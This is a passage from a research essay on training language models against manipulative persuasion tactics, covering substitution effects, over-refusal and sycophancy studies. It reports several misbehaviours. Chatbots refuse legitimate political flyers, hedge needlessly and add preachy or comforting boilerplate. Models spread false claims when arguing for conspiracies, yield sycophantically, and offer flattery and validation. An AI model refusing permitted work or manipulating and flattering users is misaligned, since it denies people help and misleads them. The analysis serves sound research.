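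But this depends on the facts being true and fairly chosen, and listeners are bad at telling whether they are. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check many of them. A stream of doubtful statistics might therefore bypass a person's judgment about as well as a guilt trip does, and the person may be less likely to notice.

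Some evidence suggests that the inaccuracy isn't what persuades people. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary information prompt but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But none of their three studies showed any sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

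This result means that replacing a true claim with a false one made no detectable difference, so a false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one. Training for persuasion would then not particularly favor or discourage false claims, and a model that has run out of useful true claims can continue with false ones. The Old Bailey prosecutors, who had a fixed set of evidence, did this when only belief change earned reward.

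False claims add more to persuasion when the truth doesn't support the conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false. The chatbot raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. Clearly false claims in favor of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the total.

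On most political issues, a persuader can find plenty of true facts for either side, so it doesn't need false ones. It can't argue nearly as well without falsehoods when the claim it defends is itself false. This is a good reason to put false information on the list, as Wei and colleagues did, and to check it seriously. An instruction in a prompt reduced the influence that most needed reducing and left most of the useful influence in place, though an instruction isn't a training penalty.

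The remaining 4.6 points could come from the false claims that were left, or from true ones presented misleadingly, which a check for false statements won't catch. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort facts they have been given, draws on earlier research showing that emphasis, the order of arguments and the precision of a number can mislead.

So far, there is little sign that chatbots use slanted statements in place of false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading ones in 37%, but only 1.4% of all conversations contained misleading statements without false ones. But the persuaders' training did not penalize false statements. Adding such a penalty would make misleading statements relatively more rewarding, and they would be harder to catch, since human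 and AI judges agreed less about them than about any other category.

### Room for substitution

The researchers in these studies changed prompts, limited the length of messages or selected the most persuasive replies. None of them trained a model with a penalty for using listed tactics. The results support the premise that unlisted methods can earn a high outcome reward, and some of those methods are manipulative. But the results don't show that a penalty would make a model adopt those methods.

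These findings also complicate the case for substitution. If dense factual claims already change opinions better than most alternatives, an outcome reward will push a model towards them with or without a penalty. The reward model in the 2025 study gave higher scores to replies with more claims and more errors, although nobody was penalizing emotional tactics. If chatbots trained with and without the penalty both ended up citing the same doubtful statistics, the penalty would have failed to address the most effective form of manipulation available, but it would not have caused substitution.

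## Legitimate emotional and persuasive speech that penalties suppress

How much honest speech a penalty suppresses depends on how often the detector mistakes such speech for a listed tactic and on what the model learns from those mistakes.

### From a wrong flag to lost speech

Suppose the subscription chatbot is in training, and a user asks for help with the message to her brother, whose health insurance really does lapse on Friday. The chatbot generates several answers, including "Your cover ends on Friday, and one accident could ruin you." The detector wrongly flags this one as a fear appeal, so it incurs the penalty λ. Another answer leaves out the accident, a third adds qualifications to the date, and a fourth declines to help. These three avoid the penalty, so training favors them more than it otherwise would.

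The reward is a single number, so it doesn't show which sentence caused the deduction or that the detector was wrong. After many such cases, the model may learn to avoid whatever the flagged messages had in common, such as a deadline mentioned next to a danger. If the outcome reward is user approval, refusing would probably lower the reward more than a bland answer would. A tactic penalty may therefore produce hedging and a flat tone more often than refusals.

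Occasional random errors by the detector wouldn't matter much. If it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of one type of message, the average reward for that type falls by $\lambda f$. Under the formula from the earlier worked example, the odds of that type against an equally good message that the detector never flags are multiplied by $e^{-\lambda f/\beta}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.3 and $\beta$ at 0.1, an error rate of 5% reduces those odds by 14%, but an error rate of 60% reduces them by 83%. A detector could wrongly flag 60% of honest warnings and still have an average error rate of 5% if such warnings were rare and it did well on everything else.

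The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 2% of 10,000 messages are manipulative, and the detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 160 of the 200 manipulative messages and 490 of the 9,800 legitimate ones. About 75% of the flagged messages are then legitimate, even though the detector is right about nearly 95% of all messages. In general, the share is

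$$P(\text{legitimate} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + ph}$$

where $p$ is the share of messages that manipulate, $h$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags.

The detector still leaves 95% of legitimate speech alone, so this doesn't mean that 75% of it disappears. Manipulation may also be much more common while a model trains to make sales. If 20% of messages were manipulative, only 20% of the flags would be wrong. But if the penalty then reduced manipulation to 2%, most of the remaining deductions would fall on legitimate messages. The model could avoid those deductions too by becoming blander, and the developer would see the number of flags keep falling.

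A good detector may have an error rate below 5%. Google DeepMind's judging model flagged only 1.9% of responses when a chatbot was helping simulated users decide, so at most 1.9% of responses there were wrongly flagged. But in the example, an error rate of about 1.6% would still make half of the flags wrong.

### How far training reduced emotive language

Jose and colleagues measured how much training against propaganda can change a model's writing. They first asked three models to write propaganda based on theses from news articles. A classifier that judged whole articles labeled 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. Instructing GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda made no difference.

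They then fine-tuned Llama on the pairs of propaganda and neutral articles described earlier and asked it for propaganda on 250 new theses.

| Llama 3.1 model | Detected techniques per article | Articles classified as propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.1 | 77% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.7 | 14% |
| DPO | 5.3 | 28% |
| ORPO | 1.8 | 10% |

The counts exclude "doubt", one of the six listed techniques, because its classifier agreed too poorly with human readers. In a blind check of 50 articles from the ORPO model, one reader judged 49 free of propaganda and another judged all 50 free of it.

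The reduction is large, but Jose and colleagues didn't test whether the articles persuaded anyone. The five counts leave out unlisted techniques, which the whole-article labels partly check for. DPO left slightly fewer listed techniques than supervised fine-tuning, yet the classifier labeled twice as many of its articles as propaganda. Those articles may have been slanted in ways the counts didn't capture, or the classifier may have reacted to something else in their style.

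The training's effect on honest persuasion is also unclear. The propaganda prompt asked for an extreme position, selective facts and a passionate, urgent tone. The neutral prompt asked Llama to remove emotionally charged language and present all viewpoints evenly. The pairs therefore taught the model to prefer calm, balanced articles to passionate, distorted ones, and weren't designed to show that an honest article can be passionate. The model could have learned to avoid distortion, to avoid passion, or just to ignore requests for propaganda.

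The ORPO model's average of 1.8 techniques was lower than the 2.2 to 2.6 that the detectors found in neutral articles written by the original Llama. The articles covered different theses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests very little emotive language was left. That is a good result when someone has asked for propaganda. Jose and colleagues could test whether the same model can still write movingly by asking it for a fundraising letter after an earthquake.

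Their detectors would be risky to use as penalties. In addition to the errors on the earthquake prayer and the "languishing" sugar prices, the name-calling classifier could flag a reporter's statement that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless". The fear classifier could mistake factual reporting for alarmism, as with a sentence about people wondering when a major earthquake would strike the West Coast. These errors occurred even though the researchers counted a technique only when the classifier was at least 90% confident.

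The flag-waving classifier had the best test results of the six, with 92% of its flags correct, but it reacted to phrases such as "our state" and "our community" regardless of context. Mayors, charities and grieving neighbors often use those phrases, so a penalty based on this classifier would repeatedly punish the same kind of honest speech.

### How models learn the wrong cue

Research on over-refusal has mostly studied dangerous requests, not persuasion, but it helps explain how a model comes to react to wording. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) presents harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Several leading models of the time refused many of these prompts, which the paper attributes to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. Llama 2, for example, called a question about how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful".

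Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced some of this behavior to the form of the training examples. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. The replies to harmful requests usually began with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and went on to explain why. Kim and Kim varied or removed the opening and kept the explanation as similar as possible. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with harmful requests drawn from two test sets:

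| Training reply to a harmful request | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 2–4% |
| Refusal in varied wording, then explanation | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2–6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 4–5% |

Removing the refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts the model answered, but made it slightly less safe. Even a friendly opening caused many false refusals, so the problem came partly from starting every such reply the same way.

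In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only when a harmful request contained a chosen word. With "shoot" as the word, the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, compared with 88% when no reply contained the stock refusal. For "steal", the rate fell from 64% to 52%. The effect also spread beyond the chosen word. Answers to harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other four words they chose. About 50 training examples were enough to make the model associate a word with refusal.

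Training on pairs of replies could give the model a stock refusal to copy if the preferred answer to every emotional request were "I can't help with manipulative content". A penalty subtracted from the reward doesn't supply a reply to copy. The results suggest that developers who train on pairs should use varied, specific preferred answers.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones during training. For a small training step on a harmful prompt $x$ paired with a refusal, they approximate the change in the probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ as

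$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $K$ measures the similarity of two prompts by how much adjusting the model's parameters for one changes its response to the other. Lu and colleagues found high similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful. Ordinary safety training hardly changed this similarity, so refusals of both rose together. By the time two of their models handled more than 90% of harmful prompts safely, they also refused more than 20% of these harmless prompts. A smaller model's probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes rose to about 10% for part of the training.

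To remedy this, the researchers trained the models to separate the two kinds of prompt internally before teaching them to refuse. On one set of harmless lookalikes not used in this training, the share that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered rose from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding harmless lookalikes to the usual training raised the share to 53%. However, a judging model preferred the general answers of the model trained with the separation step slightly less often than those of the model with ordinary safety training.

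Changing the similarity changed how far refusals spread, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The mechanism should also apply to a tactic penalty, although Lu and colleagues trained on refusals, not penalties. Measuring $K$ between fear appeals, honest warnings and misleading statistics would test the earlier worry that penalizing fear appeals might suppress the warnings but not the statistics.

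Too much training against harm can add emotional language to a model's replies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a language model compare pairs of replies and choose the less harmful one according to a written principle. They then trained a chatbot on these choices. When they trained it for too long, it answered harmful prompts too harshly or added comforting boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One reply rejected the idea that white people are superior and then assured the user that they were "valued and worthy".

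Bai and colleagues improved the replies by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and by using several principles instead of one. They also got much better results when they trained on the judge's probabilities than when they rounded them to 0 or 1. Using probabilities could also help with a tactic penalty. If a detector assigns a 55% probability that an honest warning is a fear appeal, a yes-or-no penalty deducts all of λ, whereas a penalty proportional to the probability deducts 0.55λ. But this wouldn't help if the detector wrongly assigns a probability near 100% to an honest message.

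Instructions to human raters can also cause the problem. An earlier Anthropic chatbot often gave canned replies to sensitive questions. Bai and colleagues thought a likely reason was that they had asked raters to choose the more harmless reply, a comparison that an evasive reply easily wins. They later told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer when both replies were equally harmless.

### Requests for political persuasion

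In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, including requests for persuasive essays. Grok 4 refused almost none of the requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, Claude Opus 4.1 5%, and Llama 4 9%. These rates also cover jokes, stories and requests for analysis, so the rate for persuasive essays alone could be higher or lower.

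Claude's refusal rates were low even though Anthropic had trained its models towards a principle that might seem likely to cause refusals. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded replies that fit a set of character traits, one of which is not generating rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views". It also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. The result suggests that a model can learn both, although the traits are not a list of forbidden tactics.

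Needless hedging is another possible loss, besides refusals. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic treats this as a sign of considering counterarguments, and it often improves an essay. But someone who asks for a two-minute speech in favor of a new bus route may not want a paragraph on its drawbacks. The published rates don't distinguish useful counterarguments from this kind of hedging.

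Refusal was more common in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. One refusal from Claude Opus 4 included the warning that the material "could be inflammatory or escalate tension", which sounds like a response that a penalty on emotional rhetoric might produce.

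It would be hasty to blame these refusals on a penalty on emotional tactics. The Board couldn't determine why the models refused, and it warned that the models' own explanations are unreliable. Some models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. A penalty on emotional tactics wouldn't explain that difference, since a flyer against one king can be as angry as a flyer against another. The gap between countries may come from training data, deliberate restrictions, or other parts of safety training. Whatever the cause, the 14% is a loss of legitimate speech.

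Political flyers may also be a poor guide to charity appeals or health campaigns, which are less controversial but often depend more on emotion. The only evidence on health is a weak sign that safeguards may have made Google DeepMind's supplement chatbot less engaging.

None of these tests compared otherwise identical models trained with and without a tactic penalty. They show that chatbots do refuse legitimate requests for persuasion, but not how many more refusals a tactic penalty would cause.

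### Complaints about cold and preachy chatbots

OpenAI has acknowledged problems with tone several times. After users found GPT-5 "too formal", the company made it warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It later made GPT-5.1 more conversational, and Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had openly rebelled against earlier changes to ChatGPT's personality.

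In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI reports hearing from users that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, and that it could seem "overly cautious or preachy". In one example, a user wanted help calculating the path of an arrow in a very long-distance archery scenario. GPT-5.2 Instant first explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, then gave the physics. GPT-5.3 Instant went straight to the calculation and asked for the arrow's mass and speed.

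The older model also offered unrequested comfort. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, it began by assuring them that they weren't broken. OpenAI said the model could make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, and cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." This language resembles the boilerplate in Bai and colleagues' overtrained chatbot. OpenAI also thought the older model's poem about a retiring mailman relied slightly more on sentiment than the newer model's did. GPT-5.2 Instant was therefore using emotion in the wrong places rather than simply using too little, and a penalty on emotional tactics could make this better or worse.

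In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't name a cause in training. Safety training could plausibly explain the refusals, and GPT-5's formality may have been an overcorrection for earlier sycophancy, but the company's statements don't establish either explanation. Bai and colleagues give much better evidence about causes because they could inspect their own training and see what changed when they altered it.

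Users' complaints are even weaker evidence. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) wrote that recent Claude models often took his harmless questions for something more sinister. He didn't know why, though he found similar complaints online. A model update, a change in instructions or safeguards, or a run of unusual questions could give a user this impression. The complaints are a good reason to run a test, but they can't show that Anthropic penalizes particular tactics.

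### Is some lost speech an acceptable price?

A defender of penalties can accept all this and still think a few flat fundraising letters are a small loss compared with the harm that penalties are meant to prevent. Language models can produce manipulative messages cheaply and in enormous numbers, while a person who gets a bland draft can usually add the feeling herself. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, reports that many leading models readily complied when asked to persuade people to commit crimes. Terrorist groups could use this to radicalize vulnerable people on a large scale.

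This argument is convincing as a reason to refuse to help with terrorist recruitment, but less so as a reason to penalize fear appeals in general. The problem with a recruitment request is its goal, and a calm, factual recruitment message could also do great harm. A model can refuse such requests without becoming worse at writing wildfire warnings.

For ordinary manipulation, whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is, how much of it returns in unlisted forms, and how much value legitimate messages lose. In the base-rate example, the detector flagged 490 legitimate messages and 160 manipulative ones. If the penalty eliminated all of them and changed nothing else, it would be worthwhile only if preventing one manipulative message did more than three times as much good as losing one legitimate message did harm. If half of the manipulation returned in an equally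 harmful unlisted form, this ratio of good to harm would have to be more than six. If each legitimate message only became plainer and lost a quarter of its value, a ratio of about 0.8 would be enough, provided no manipulation returned. In a sales chatbot that manipulated in 20% of its messages, even losing all the flagged legitimate messages would require a ratio of only 0.25.

A strict penalty also teaches behavior that users can't easily talk the model out of, which is an advantage Anthropic sees in firm rules. A scammer and the worried sister can both claim that a deadline is real, and the chatbot often can't check. A model that had learned to avoid all urgency would hinder the scammer but also fail to help the sister.

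The defense therefore works best where a chatbot speaks for a company that wants something from the listener. The subscription company can drop guilt and fear from its renewal notices with little harm to its customers, who need only the price and the end date. The defense works much less well where the chatbot helps people write to each other. The sister could write her own message, but someone who struggles with the language or is too distressed to find the words may depend on the chatbot. If it refuses or writes a vague draft for that person, the brother could fail to renew in time.

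## What sycophancy training shows about both effects

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. It is a useful comparison for tactic penalties because researchers have trained models against it and measured which good behaviors the models also lost.

A chatbot is being sycophantic if it correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then switches to Sydney because the user replies, "Are you sure? I think it's Sydney." If the chatbot had said Sydney and the user had pasted in an encyclopedia entry about Canberra, switching would have been right. The two switches look alike because both follow a user's disagreement, just as a true deadline and a false one can be worded identically. But the capital of Australia is easy to check, so researchers can count both the bad switches that training removes and the good ones it removes with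 them.

### Giving in and being corrected

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, call the bad switch *unsupported yielding*: the model abandons a correct answer although the user has offered nothing new. In *rational updating*, the model corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. The two rates are

$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{correct answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{correct first answers}}$$

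$$R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected on evidence}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$$

A model that never changes an answer scores 0 on both rates. Researchers usually report only the first, as the sycophancy rate, so this model would get a perfect score.

Ma and colleagues tested four open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. After its first answer, a model received one of three messages: a message that proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, a reference note with supporting evidence, or the same note presented as the user's personal opinion. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure, averaged over four question sets, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after a reference note.

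The researchers then used DPO to teach the models to keep a correct answer under pressure. In separate runs they taught updating on evidence, or both together. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Questions | Trained on | Yielding | Updating on a note | Updating on the user's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | Pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
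| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA (math problems) | Pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Pressure only | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | Pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On EX-FEVER, training against pressure reduced the good behavior more than the bad. The share of mistakes the model corrected after reading a note fell by 53.7 points. The untrained model had corrected about 80% on a separate half of those questions, so training removed most of that ability. It also made the model's first answers 7.1 points less accurate.

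The training examples probably explain much of this. Keeping the answer was right in all the pressure examples, so "never change your answer" fitted them as well as "don't change it without a reason". If training included many false deadlines and hardly any true ones, a tactic penalty could similarly teach the model never to mention deadlines.

But training against pressure doesn't always reduce updating. On PopQA, training against pressure alone reduced yielding and improved updating. The results may differ because PopQA notes often state the answer directly, whereas EX-FEVER notes may require the model to combine several facts, though the experiment didn't test this. On EX-FEVER, training on both kinds of example kept about four-fifths of the reduction in yielding and slightly increased updating.

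Training on both improved at least one of the three measures but worsened another in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. That count slightly overstates the problem, because it includes a case where Google's Gemma 3 lost only 0.5 points of updating. Qwen3-8B was a bigger failure, giving in more often on all four sets after DPO training against pressure. It had given in only 17% of the time before training, so it had less room to improve.

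### Valid corrections that models reject

An earlier experiment suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user suggest the right answer, adding "I am not sure". Three models fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The comparison doesn't include the original models, which may already have been reluctant to accept corrections.

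The user in this test also offers no evidence, so a hesitant suggestion looks the same to the model whether it is right or wrong. Rejecting it isn't necessarily unreasonable, but ideally the model would work through the question again with the suggestion in mind.

That is roughly what Beigi and colleagues' method, SMART, encourages. It searches through many lines of reasoning, scores each step by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, and uses those scores in reinforcement learning. A Qwen2.5 model trained this way accepted 79.6% of the valid corrections, compared with 46.7% for the version fine-tuned to disagree. When the user's question contained a mistake, the SMART model answered correctly 50.3% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the fine-tuned version and 11.5% without any mitigation.

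When simply asked to think step by step, Qwen accepted 73.3% of valid corrections but answered only 7.5% of the misleading questions correctly. The extra reasoning seems to have helped it justify whatever the user suggested.

Instructions can go wrong in other ways. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models contested yes-or-no questions with a hint towards one answer. Their score compares how often a model says yes after opposite hints:

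$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{hint towards yes})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{hint towards no})}$$

A score of 0 means the hint makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model says yes ten times as often when the user hints at yes. Adding "Do not be sycophantic" to the prompt lowered the score for some models and raised it for others, including Llama 4 Scout.

A longer prompt worked much better. It included ten worked examples of considering what the answer would be if the user had assumed the opposite. When the hints sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. But Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to go against the hint, and the longer prompt pushed it further, to a score as low as −0.37. A model with that score says yes less than half as often when the user hints at yes as when the user hints at no. Bhalla and Gligorić report that the longer prompt didn't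 make models less responsive to genuine evidence, but a tendency to go against the user's hint is still a bias.

### Why the two behaviors move together

A low sycophancy score can partly reflect a general resistance to changing answers, even in much larger models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the reliable source's answer only 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

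Instructions not to defer to users also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, although the instructions mentioned only users. The reductions in deference to users and in responsiveness to reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87 in four frontier models and 0.90 in two open models, where the researchers also tried changing internal activity directly.

Some of that lost responsiveness was harmless, since half of the suggested answers were wrong. The researchers therefore tested correct and incorrect suggestions separately in the open models, after setting 1,000 of their billions of weights to zero. They chose weights that supported sycophantic answers but mattered little for ordinary ones. The models then gave in to users less, but also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed.

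Ma and colleagues found a similar overlap between yielding and updating. They identified the 50 artificial neurons that contributed most to each behavior on TruthfulQA, and 32 to 45 of the 50 were the same, depending on the model.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found, in its middle and later layers, a clearer separation between the internal patterns for agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one. Strengthening the pattern for false agreement raised that behavior by an average of 16.6 points across layers, but neither true agreement nor praise changed by much more than a point.

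The two results may be compatible. Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly used questions such as 18 − 12, and only ones the model could answer by itself. A model that knows the answer can tell a true claim from a false one, but a model that starts with the wrong answer has to judge the evidence. If manipulation works similarly, it should be easier to train a model to stop citing deadlines it knows are false than to train it to stop citing doubtful ones without also losing the true ones.

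### Whether flattery replaces agreement

The results so far concern the loss of good behavior. In substitution, a model that can no longer please users by agreeing with their mistakes would please them in another way, such as by praising their work or approving of how they treated a friend.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work, which a model can do without changing its position on anything. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) distinguishes uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and found that people tended to see obsequiousness negatively but excitement positively. A chatbot rewarded for approval could therefore stop endorsing false claims but become more excited about other things.

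No study seems to have directly tested whether penalizing one form of sycophancy increases others. Such a test would train two copies of a model on user approval, penalize agreement with false claims in only one, and compare how often each flatters users or validates bad behavior. The anti-pressure training by Ma and colleagues had no separate reward for approval, so it lacked the incentive that is supposed to cause substitution.

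Indirect evidence suggests that flattery would more likely persist than increase. Vennemeyer and colleagues changed agreement with little effect on praise. Shapira and colleagues found that removing the weights behind factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on overly positive feedback or excessive moral validation.

They also found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. Factual sycophancy may therefore have less to do with pleasing people than its name suggests. If a model agrees because it gives the user's claim too much weight as evidence, training it to weigh claims better needn't create pressure to flatter. But these experiments changed models that had already been trained, so they can't rule out that continued training on approval would increase flattery.

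Even without substitution, a developer could mistake a narrow improvement for a broad one. The AI therapist, for example, scored better on standard sycophancy tests but remained harmful.

### A model that learned to take no side

The closest thing to a substitution test is research on *social sycophancy*, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, feelings or self-image, often where there is no correct answer to check. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that language models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for humans. Emotional validation is often appropriate, so the gap doesn't show how much of the models' validation is excessive.

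In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to prefer replies that neither endorsed nor criticized the user. They tested it on statements describing harmful behavior or an intention to cause harm. A judging model classified 96% of its replies as neutral, up from 33% before training.

But the replies often sided with the user in other ways. One user wrote that he didn't really love his girlfriend and had cheated on her the previous weekend. The neutral model replied that his feelings were valid and that the situation didn't define his worth, without addressing whether he should have cheated. The judge checked for explicit endorsement or criticism, so it let this reassurance pass.

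The neutral model validated users' feelings and accepted their framing more often than a model trained with the researchers' own method. This shows that a reply can pass a test for endorsement and still leave a user feeling endorsed. Unlisted manipulation could get past a detector in the same way. Because the comparison is between two trained models, it doesn't show that neutrality training increased validation.

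The researchers' own method, PlurPO, uses a frozen copy of the model to identify people affected by the user's situation and predict which replies each would find unacceptable. Training then favors replies that neither the user nor any of these people would reject. Among replies that took an explicit side, the endorsement rate fell from 52% to 3% for harmful statements and from 83% to 49% for ordinary requests for advice, where the human rate was 50%.

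PlurPO had drawbacks too. On Reddit posts about personal conflicts, it led the model to wrongly clear far fewer users, but also to blame more users whom Reddit had cleared. On ordinary advice, endorsement fell with each round of training, in one run from 83% to 70% and then to 45%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that more rounds would push it further below the human rate. A developer who kept training because endorsement was still falling could end up with a needlessly critical chatbot.

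The training also produced a new fault. In 27% of replies to the harmful statements, the model wrote as if it were one of the people in the user's story, for example by describing its own hurt feelings. An extra round of training reduced this to 5%. A test for endorsement alone would have missed this fault. It isn't substitution in the earlier sense, because nobody had rewarded it as a way to please the user.

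### Training for warmth and coldness

Research on warmth tests whether changing a model's emotional tone makes it agree with more false claims. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote chatbot replies to be warmer while keeping their content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them for *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and it was also wider than usual when users said they were sad. Most scores for general knowledge and math barely changed, so the models hadn't simply become less capable.

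This may still be compatible with the finding that praise and agreement are separable, because warmth is broader than praise and fine-tuning on thousands of replies can change many behaviors at once. Warmth also doesn't have to increase sycophancy, since OpenAI reported no increase when it made GPT-5 friendlier.

The researchers also trained two of the models to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across tests, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Removing emotional language therefore didn't generally make the models agree with more false claims, which is mild evidence against one kind of substitution. However, this training didn't reward user approval either.

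The cold models are only partly reassuring about tactic penalties. They suggest that a chatbot can lose its emotional language and stay accurate. But accuracy on trivia and medical questions doesn't show whether it can still comfort a grieving customer or write a moving appeal for earthquake relief.

### Where the comparison fails

Sycophancy experiments can distinguish between yielding to pressure and updating on evidence because their questions usually have right answers. Ma and colleagues also chose evidence that supported the correct answer and avoided unreliable or conflicting sources. There is no answer key for how frightened a brother should be about losing his health insurance, or for how much guilt belongs in a request for an apology.

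Studies of social sycophancy have to use human judgments as their standard, such as Reddit users' verdicts or the rate at which people endorse someone's actions. Matching a rate is a weak test by itself, because a model could endorse as many users as humans would and still endorse the wrong ones. Similarly, a developer couldn't show that a penalty had preserved legitimate fear appeals by checking that fear appeals were as common as in human writing, because the model might be using them to sell insurance and leaving them out of wildfire warnings.

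Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test for sycophancy that doesn't require a factual error. A reply is sycophantic if the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply moves towards it, and the reply becomes less honest or well reasoned as a result, for instance by leaving out a needed correction. Warmth and agreement aren't enough on their own. This test is closer to what a manipulation detector needs, but the third condition takes judgment, and the evidence so far that people can apply the test comes from a pilot with 48 examples.

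Influence also runs in the opposite direction, since a sycophantic model gives way to the user, while a manipulative one changes what the user thinks or does. The Old Bailey prosecutor could have resisted every doubt the juror raised and still invented a confession. Training a model to stand firm might even make it more persistent when it tries to persuade someone.

The comparison with sycophancy training works best for persuasive claims that someone can check. A developer can check whether a subscription ends on Friday, just as they can check the capital of Australia, so they could count how many false deadlines a penalty removes and how many true ones it removes too. It is much harder to measure how much worse a penalty has made a condolence letter when every sentence in it is still true.

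## Training designs meant to avoid both effects

A developer could try to avoid both substitution and excess suppression by changing the outcome reward, the target of the penalty, the training examples, the training prompt, or the explanation the model learns from. Researchers have tried few of these changes on manipulation, so much of the evidence comes from related problems.

### Removing or capping the reward for influence

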